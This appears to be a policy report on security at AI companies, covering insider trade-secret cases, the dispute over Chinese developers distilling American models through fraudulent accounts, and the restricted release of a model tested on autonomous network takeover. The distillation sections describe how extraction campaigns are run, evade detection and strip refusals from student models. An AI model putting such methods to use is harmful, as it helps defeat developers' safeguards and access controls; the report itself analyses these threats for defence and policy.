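| Who gains | The thief intends an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | The thief intends or knows that a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent will benefit |
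| Harm to the owner | The thief intends or knows that the owner will suffer | No proof needed |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No proof needed |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

Espionage is easier to prove when the buyer is plainly a state. Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold the chemical company DuPont's secrets to Chinese state-owned companies, and an appeal court upheld his convictions, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). He was sentenced to 15 years in prison and had to give up $28 million in profits, according to JD Supra. In Ding's case, Chhabria saw nothing in the trial evidence that tied the people he worked with in China to the state.

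A company can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court can order the thief to stop using the secret and award the owner's losses, plus any profit the thief made beyond those losses. It can set a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages on top and make the thief pay the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of a laptop or drive before the person who owns it hears of the suit. The company only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, but few engineers could pay damages equal to the value of a supercomputer design.

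### Why a court cannot make the information secret again

A judge can order a thief to hand over a laptop and delete an account, but nobody can be sure that he hasn't kept another copy, and an engineer who has read the files can't be made to forget them. If a method becomes generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, and companies that had no part in the theft may use it.

The later a verdict comes, the less it can achieve. RAND's July 2026 report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, it would have fallen to about one forty-fifth of its starting level in the 44 months between Ding's first upload and the verdict. Ding's files concerned hardware and data-centre software, which may age more slowly, but anyone who had received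 them would still have had years to use them before the trial.

American courts also have little power over people and companies abroad. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The government has begun to use sanctions, imposing the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

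In October the State Department used the same Act against Zhisuan and the start-up investor MiraclePlus, along with three related entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports, and China's commerce ministry protested. Sanctions can reach companies that will never appear before an American jury and might discourage investors from backing a similar start-up, but they don't recover the stolen files.

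### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Prosecutors say that around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Executives used the room to meet and to brief government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan, the man accused of planting the recorder, used AI chatbots to help him build and conceal it.

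According to the complaint, as reported in Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, surveillance footage showed Alfozan near the room, which he had no permission to use, several times before the discovery. On 5 October he allegedly went in to retrieve the recorder, and an unattended bag found that day held his wallet and a similar device. The authorities arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

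By late November the allegations had grown. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, prosecutors told the court that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. The complaint dated the conference-room device only to about 28 September, so most of these recordings would have to be older.

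Prosecutors also say Alfozan photographed the terms of a confidential deal and was in contact with the Saudi communications minister. They say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the minister's department and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. On 20 November they asked again for his release, after he had been refused bail as a flight risk.

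The charge announced in October was illegal interception of conversations. This gives prosecutors a considerable advantage after Ding's partial acquittal, because they can prove the charge without showing that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret or that Alfozan meant to help Saudi Arabia.

The arrest came only nine days after the discovery. This may be partly because a recorder behind a television is obviously suspicious, while uploading PDF files can look like part of an engineer's job.

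### Know-how that fits in a short conversation

A person talking for 160 hours at 150 words a minute would say about 1.4 million words, which take up less than 10 megabytes as text. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a million megabytes. A ten-minute explanation takes up about 9 kilobytes as text, so it could be sent in under a minute and a half over a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, the limit RAND suggests for some servers that hold weights.

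Even a few words can still be very valuable. Suppose a company tries thirty ways of preparing its training data, at a million dollars each, and only one works well. A competitor's engineer who hears which one over lunch can skip the other 29, if she has the skill to use the tip. Nobody could pass on 14,000 pages about a supercomputer over lunch, but the company may never find out about a tip this short.

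RAND identifies 44 ways that attackers could obtain algorithmic insights, in nine categories. Its experts judged that routes that need no hacking, such as spying through people, are highly feasible for attackers at every level. Some leaks are accidental, as when a researcher says too much in a conference talk or works on a train where another passenger can see the screen.

RAND defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five grades of attacker as its levels for weights.

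| Level | Main measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Ordinary good security, with information shared only where the job requires it | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but manageable for an ordinary company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, limits on travel, remote work and communication | The company has to reorganise how it works, and may need government help |

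These measures are in addition to protecting the weights, which can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company may still choose different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. RAND lets companies decide which insights deserve which level. It expects that, at the higher levels, protecting insights will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions apply to conversations and documents across the company.

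### Dividing up access

RAND's central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people or machines hold all of it. If a company split its methods evenly among ten teams, a dishonest member of one team could take only a tenth of them. Ding wrote data-centre software, but prosecutors said his job gave him access to information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. He needed some of this to write software for those machines, but narrower access might still have kept some of the seven categories of secrets from him.

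Dividing information between teams hampers research, because a team that can't see another team's experiments may repeat its failures or miss uses for its successes. Some people, including executives, still have to know everything, so a recorder in the executives' conference room could defeat much of the division. An internal AI assistant that searches the whole company's messages would also undo the division unless it answered each employee only from what that employee is allowed to see.

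### Screening staff

A background check before hiring would probably have found nothing on Ding, because Google hired him three years before his first upload. Repeated checks during his employment would have had a better chance, because by 2023 he was running another company and pitching it to investors.

Checking every employee also produces many false alarms. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and uses a check that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of honest staff. The check would flag four thieves and about 100 honest people. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 25 honest employees for each thief. A flag is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone, though it does justify looking at their file transfers or asking about an outside job.

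### Limits on job changes

Employees who leave a company take know-how with them even if they copy nothing. The company could bar them from joining a competitor for a year, perhaps while paying them. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, it would fall by almost two-thirds during that year, so much of what a departing researcher knows would go out of date.

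California, where both engineers worked, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. The federal law on civil trade-secret suits also bars judges from blocking a new job merely because of what the person knows. Engineers who can change jobs freely spread good methods and can leave a bad employer, and keeping them out of work for a year wastes scarce skill.

Such limits would have done little in either case. Ding worked for other companies while Google still employed him, in breach of his contract, and Alfozan allegedly made his recordings while working at OpenAI. The limits fit better in a case like Anthony Levandowski's. He took secrets from Google's self-driving car project and became an executive at Uber, though criminal law already covered the files he took. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of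 Justice, but President Trump pardoned him in 2021 before he had served the sentence.

### Scrutiny of foreign employees

Mint reports that after Alfozan's arrest, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, warned that poor oversight of foreign nationals at AI companies threatened national security. A foreign state can appeal to an engineer's loyalty, threaten relatives at home or offer money through a recruitment programme like the one Ding applied to.

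Two cases cannot show that foreign employees steal more often than others. That would require comparing theft rates among foreign and American staff, and the known cases partly reflect whom investigators choose to watch. Scrutiny of foreigners would also miss thefts for American competitors. Both Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents, and US law generally forbids employers from treating permanent residents worse than citizens because of their status, unless a law or government contract requires it.

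The Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, gives some evidence of what happens when investigators concentrate on one country. Investigators accused Anming Hu, a scientist in the United States, of hiding ties to a Chinese institution from NASA. The judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Critics said several such prosecutions involved minor administrative failings at worst, the American Institute of Physics reported. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, according to The Wire China.

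Hu's acquittal shows that investigators can accuse an innocent scientist, but not how often they do so or how much research is lost as a result. Suspicion could also backfire if it drives foreign researchers out of a company, because they would take what they remember with them, possibly to a competitor abroad.

A company can instead watch all its staff for suspicious conduct. Ding's case had several warning signs unrelated to his nationality. He held senior posts at two other companies, copied more than a thousand documents to a private account, and was in China on days when someone scanned his badge at a Google building.

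## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation dispute

A competitor can pay for access to a stronger model like any other customer, ask it many questions, and train its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. It doesn't require copying the model's weights or recruiting an insider. RAND's limits on outgoing data do little to prevent it, because the answers are what the company sells. During 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale, and Washington and Beijing disagree about whether this is theft.

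### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first picks a skill the student lacks, such as repairing faulty programs, and writes thousands of varied questions that require it, because random questions would waste money. It sends these to the teacher, often asking for step-by-step reasoning, because the student can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

Then it filters the answers, throwing out refusals, duplicates and mistakes. To check an answer, it can run a program to see whether it works, compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or have another model score an essay.

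Finally, a training program adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining answers more probable. For a question *x* and an answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the program tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. A token assigned a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one assigned 90% adds about 0.1. The program lowers the average loss over all the answers, as in ordinary training, except that a model wrote the text.

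Distillation can require only a small number of examples. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 article that NDTV carried. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

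A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them against a checklist, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The student learns from its own attempts, so it does not have to imitate the teacher's wording.

### What distillation transfers, and what it costs

The student can learn how the teacher handles the kinds of problem in the training set, and can pick up some of the teacher's mistakes. It does not get the teacher's weights, and its developer does not find out how the teacher was built or what the teacher's developer plans to build next. The student must already be fairly good to gain much from expert answers. According to NDTV, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned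 that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

Safeguards may not carry over to the student model either. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and someone collecting useful answers has good reason to delete them. The student's developer can add refusals later, but if the developer publishes the weights, users can train the model to stop refusing.

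Collecting a model's answers is cheap. At $20 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $640,000. If long passages of reasoning raised the average to 10,000 tokens, the cost would be $3.2 million. Flat-rate subscriptions could make it much lower. The developer copying the model still has to pay for chips, engineers and a base model, so it saves less than a thief who takes finished weights, but it doesn't have to pay for the research that made the original model's answers good.

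### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

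MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot sought similar skills and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks the rewritten questions were meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics.

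Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and technical data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity.

In September Anthropic published much larger figures and accused at least seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The costs below again assume 2,000 tokens per exchange at $20 per million tokens.

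| Developer | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | $520,000 |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | $136,000 |
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | $6,000 |
| Alibaba | September, for May to July | over 151 million | $6 million |
| Moonshot | September, for May to July | over 23 million | $920,000 |
| DeepSeek | September, for 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | $484,000 |
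| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | September, for June and July | over 3.4 million | $136,000 |

The increase since February could mean more distillation, better detection or both. The counts also depend on which accounts Anthropic has linked to a company so far. Tom's Hardware reports that in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts to Alibaba for April to June. The September count of exchanges, which covers an overlapping period, is five times as large but involves only about 3,500 accounts.

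Anthropic competes with these companies and has long campaigned for restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the accusation being believed. It described its methods in February but did not publish the account records an outsider would need to check them. Still, the technical details and the confirmation from other companies make the accusation more credible than a total alone would.

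### Testing the advisory of September 2026

On 23 April, two months after the February report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum describing deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns by organisations based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The office promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

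The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed with a joint advisory on 8 September, a date given in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). That was 197 days after Anthropic's first report, and Alibaba's alleged campaign took place in between.

In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They recommend that American AI companies:

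- look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance;
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training material;
- share what they see with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, because each of them sees only part of a campaign.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek cannot all be right. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve models were public.

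Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released several new versions of V3, ending with V3.2 in December 2025. If the agencies mean the whole V3 family, DeepSeek could have trained V3.2 on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that would mean DeepSeek kept collecting answers into the autumn, well after mid-2025. It also wouldn't explain R1, whose last update came out before GPT-5. Somebody probably merged lists from different periods.

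A drafting error like this makes the rest of the list harder to rely on, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent. For DeepSeek, the agencies name models and skills but don't give the number of requests, a date for each model or a sample of the traffic. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although it is open-weight. The agencies may have better evidence in secret files. They may also have relied partly on what the American companies told them, in which case the advisory doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's report.

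The claim that distillation is at the core of the strategy needs the most evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded before the advisory came out that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At the prices assumed above, the answers that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost $6,000. The agencies' objection holds only if they are counting what American companies spent developing the teacher models, or if DeepSeek took far more from other models than from Claude.

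### The Chinese defence

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to NDTV, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Much of this defence is true. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The documents Reuters reviewed show Chinese universities and companies openly publishing work based on American models. In 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material in several languages. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories but do not tell companies to distil American models.

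None of this answers the complaint about false accounts. A university team that reports its use of o1 in a paper is quite different from a company that uses thousands of fake accounts to conceal what it is doing. Some Chinese developers also seem worried about the distinction, since they have asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

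People who know the industry also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Another objection is that the accusers did something similar. American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the writers. When Anthropic made its accusation, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the taunt "How the turn tables" in its headline. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) then called questions about who owns the data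 in AI systems fraught.

The comparison is partly fair, because a company that defends learning from other people's text without permission can't easily argue that learning from its own model's text is wrong in itself. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. That ruling suggests a similar approach to distillation, which would put less weight on the learning and more on how the developer got the material.

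### Whether distillation breaks the law

Distillation is not illegal, according to NDTV, but it often breaks a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Either company could close a violator's account or sue for damages. A lawsuit would be difficult. If a developer gets access through a reseller, the reseller may be the only party that accepted the terms, and a Chinese developer with no property in the United States can ignore an American judgment.

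Other branches of law are poorly suited to distillation disputes. American copyright protects works by human authors, which excludes much of what a model writes. Trade-secret law lets people study a product they obtained honestly, though using false names to get access weakens that defence. The federal law against hacking might cover someone who returns under a new name after a company bans them. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

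A prosecutor would therefore do better to focus on the fraudulent accounts than on the training. The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that the House Select Committee on China was planning in April to recommend sending such cases to the Justice Department. But the defendants may be beyond the FBI's reach, unlike the engineers charged in California.

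### Detecting accounts and altering answers

AI companies can act against distillation without waiting for a court or Congress. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, or about 860 for each of the 3,500 accounts. Volume alone is weak evidence of distillation, because a program that writes software for an honest customer can also send hundreds of requests a day. According to Exame, the accounts were detected because they all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, but distillers can vary their prompts once they know this.

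Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. This traffic looks like ordinary use because real customers wrote the requests. Some of the forwarded conversations in the campaigns contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies, so the practice also harmed people who had no part in the dispute.

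Closing accounts stops them from gathering more answers but does not recover those already collected. Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, but honest customers would lose some time and privacy.

The agencies' advice to alter answers carries a greater risk. Suppose a company has five million honest accounts and 3,500 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags one honest account in a thousand. The company would give worse answers to about 3,150 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 honest ones. If an altered answer were a program with a subtle error, an honest customer might use the program. The agencies say that Chinese companies test answers for signs of such countermeasures, so the distillers might notice the error before the customers did.

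Hiding the reasoning is safer, since most customers need only the answer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic has also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Older models matter because distillers target models with weaker defences. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

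Some evidence suggests that these defences work. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This is one anonymous account, and the company did release a smaller model that month. Zhipu says a new design lets the smaller model match others about three times its size. If that's true, it supports the people who credit Chinese engineering.

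### Sharing data between competitors

A distiller that OpenAI has banned can move to Anthropic or Google the same day. If the three companies compared payment details and account patterns, each could block it sooner. The Straits Times reported in April that they had started to share such information.

AI companies' lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Rivals who exchange customer lists could also use them to divide the market or shut out a newcomer. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow sharing for security. But they would judge each case on its facts, so cautious lawyers slow the exchange.

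The United States has dealt with this problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyberattacks, and a year later Congress exempted such sharing by statute. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation, to be followed by a statutory exemption.

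The statement would be quicker because it does not need Congress. The exemption would have to be narrow, covering technical signs of fraud but not prices or joint decisions about whom to serve. The terms that ban training competing models apply to American start-ups as well as Chinese companies, so the three largest developers could easily use a shared blacklist to keep out new competitors.

### H.R. 8283

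Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. As introduced, the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of the requests, or from how their timing matches the development of another model.

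Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the foreign organisations that had carried out such attacks and those that had supplied the accounts. It would have to report to Congress 30 days later and provide updates for three years. According to *Just Security*, the bill would also create a public list of attackers, have officials vote on adding them to a trade blacklist, and allow but not require the president to freeze their property. *Just Security*'s contributor likes this discretion because a government can bargain with a threat that it is free to withdraw.

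Critics quoted in a Taiwanese press article, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the law to apply only when there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

The text supports their objection. A French start-up that used a paid account in its own name to train a product on Claude's answers could count as an attacker if Anthropic's terms forbade it. Requiring fraud would exclude the start-up and still cover the conduct Anthropic has described. The DeepSeek dates in the September advisory are a good reason to publish the evidence.

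The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, but there is no sign that either chamber has passed it. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* named three bills on chips and chip-making equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to attach. H.R. 8283 was not among them, though it could still be elsewhere in the package.

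A more modest proposal from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards against distillation. The institute would have 180 days just to begin talking to companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Moonshot usually releases a major new model within that time.

### Trade sanctions

The administration can already punish distillers by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou writes that, as of mid-October,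 the administration had put no company on the list for distillation. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would achieve little by itself. The company is already on the Entity List, as House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, and Anthropic says Zhipu distilled Claude anyway. Anthropic already doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so distillers get access through false accounts, which a listing wouldn't stop. A listing may even make distillation more attractive by cutting off other American technology.

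Freezing a company's property would hurt more, but it would also hurt Americans. The two committees found Chinese open-weight models in use across the American economy, and businesses that have built products on them would need to know whether they could keep using them. A freeze also wouldn't undo the copying, because once a distilled model's weights are public, other Chinese developers can learn from it without using Claude.

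Restricting access to chips seems to have more effect. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times citing people familiar with the matter. But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so it gives them no particular reason to stop distilling.

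## Giving defenders a head start: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A company that controls access to its model can decide whose software gets checked for flaws first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Giving defenders access first is an example of staged access.

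### The network-attack test

Britain's AISI tested whether the model could completely take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

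In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

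The model started inside a network where nobody was watching for intruders, no security software tried to block it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, completed the 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview, but not to a competitor's model of similar ability.

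### Who got in, and who chose them

Anthropic chose the first members. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credit for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

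Starting with large software makers made sense because a fix in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. But the list also favoured companies that Anthropic already knew well, including Amazon and Google, which are among Anthropic's largest investors.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and they also had to meet its security requirements. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

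A week later, Anthropic launched two models of the same class after developing safeguards against misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). It released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic had thus kept models of this class from ordinary customers for nine weeks. The US government then suspended all access to both models through an export control directive. It later agreed to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, according to announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

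In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the lowest as open to applications from security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The middle tier also allows authorised test attacks. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the members of this tier.

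### The warning to the banks

On the day of the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury and warned them about Mythos. Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many were already in Washington for another meeting, which made a same-day warning easier. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

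Anthropic had told US officials about the model's hacking abilities before it announced them, so the government could act at once. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it delayed the release because it lacked strong enough safeguards. Both explanations may be true, but an informal agreement is fragile. At the time, the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

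Banks that had heard the warning still needed people to make repairs. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws in the second quarter, in addition to 3,000 staff in that area, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*. The bank's chief executive put the cost of repairing flaws and dealing with regulatory problems at "a couple hundred million plus" dollars. A small bank or a hospital could not respond on that scale.

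### From a flaw to an installed fix

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a free library of encryption code that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate by which a browser recognises a website, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. Flaws in open-source software like this generally go through five steps:

1. The model reads the program's code, suspects a flaw and tries to prove it, for example by making the program crash.
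2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic also checks whether a fix already exists.
3. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, receive the report privately. This is coordinated disclosure.
4. The maintainers write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs the new version. A router manufacturer has to build it into its own software first, and then the router's owner has to update the router.

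Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the flaw. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with an extra 14 days for maintainers who are making progress. Once a fix is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. This wait helps users only partly, because a skilled attacker can work out what the fix changed by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

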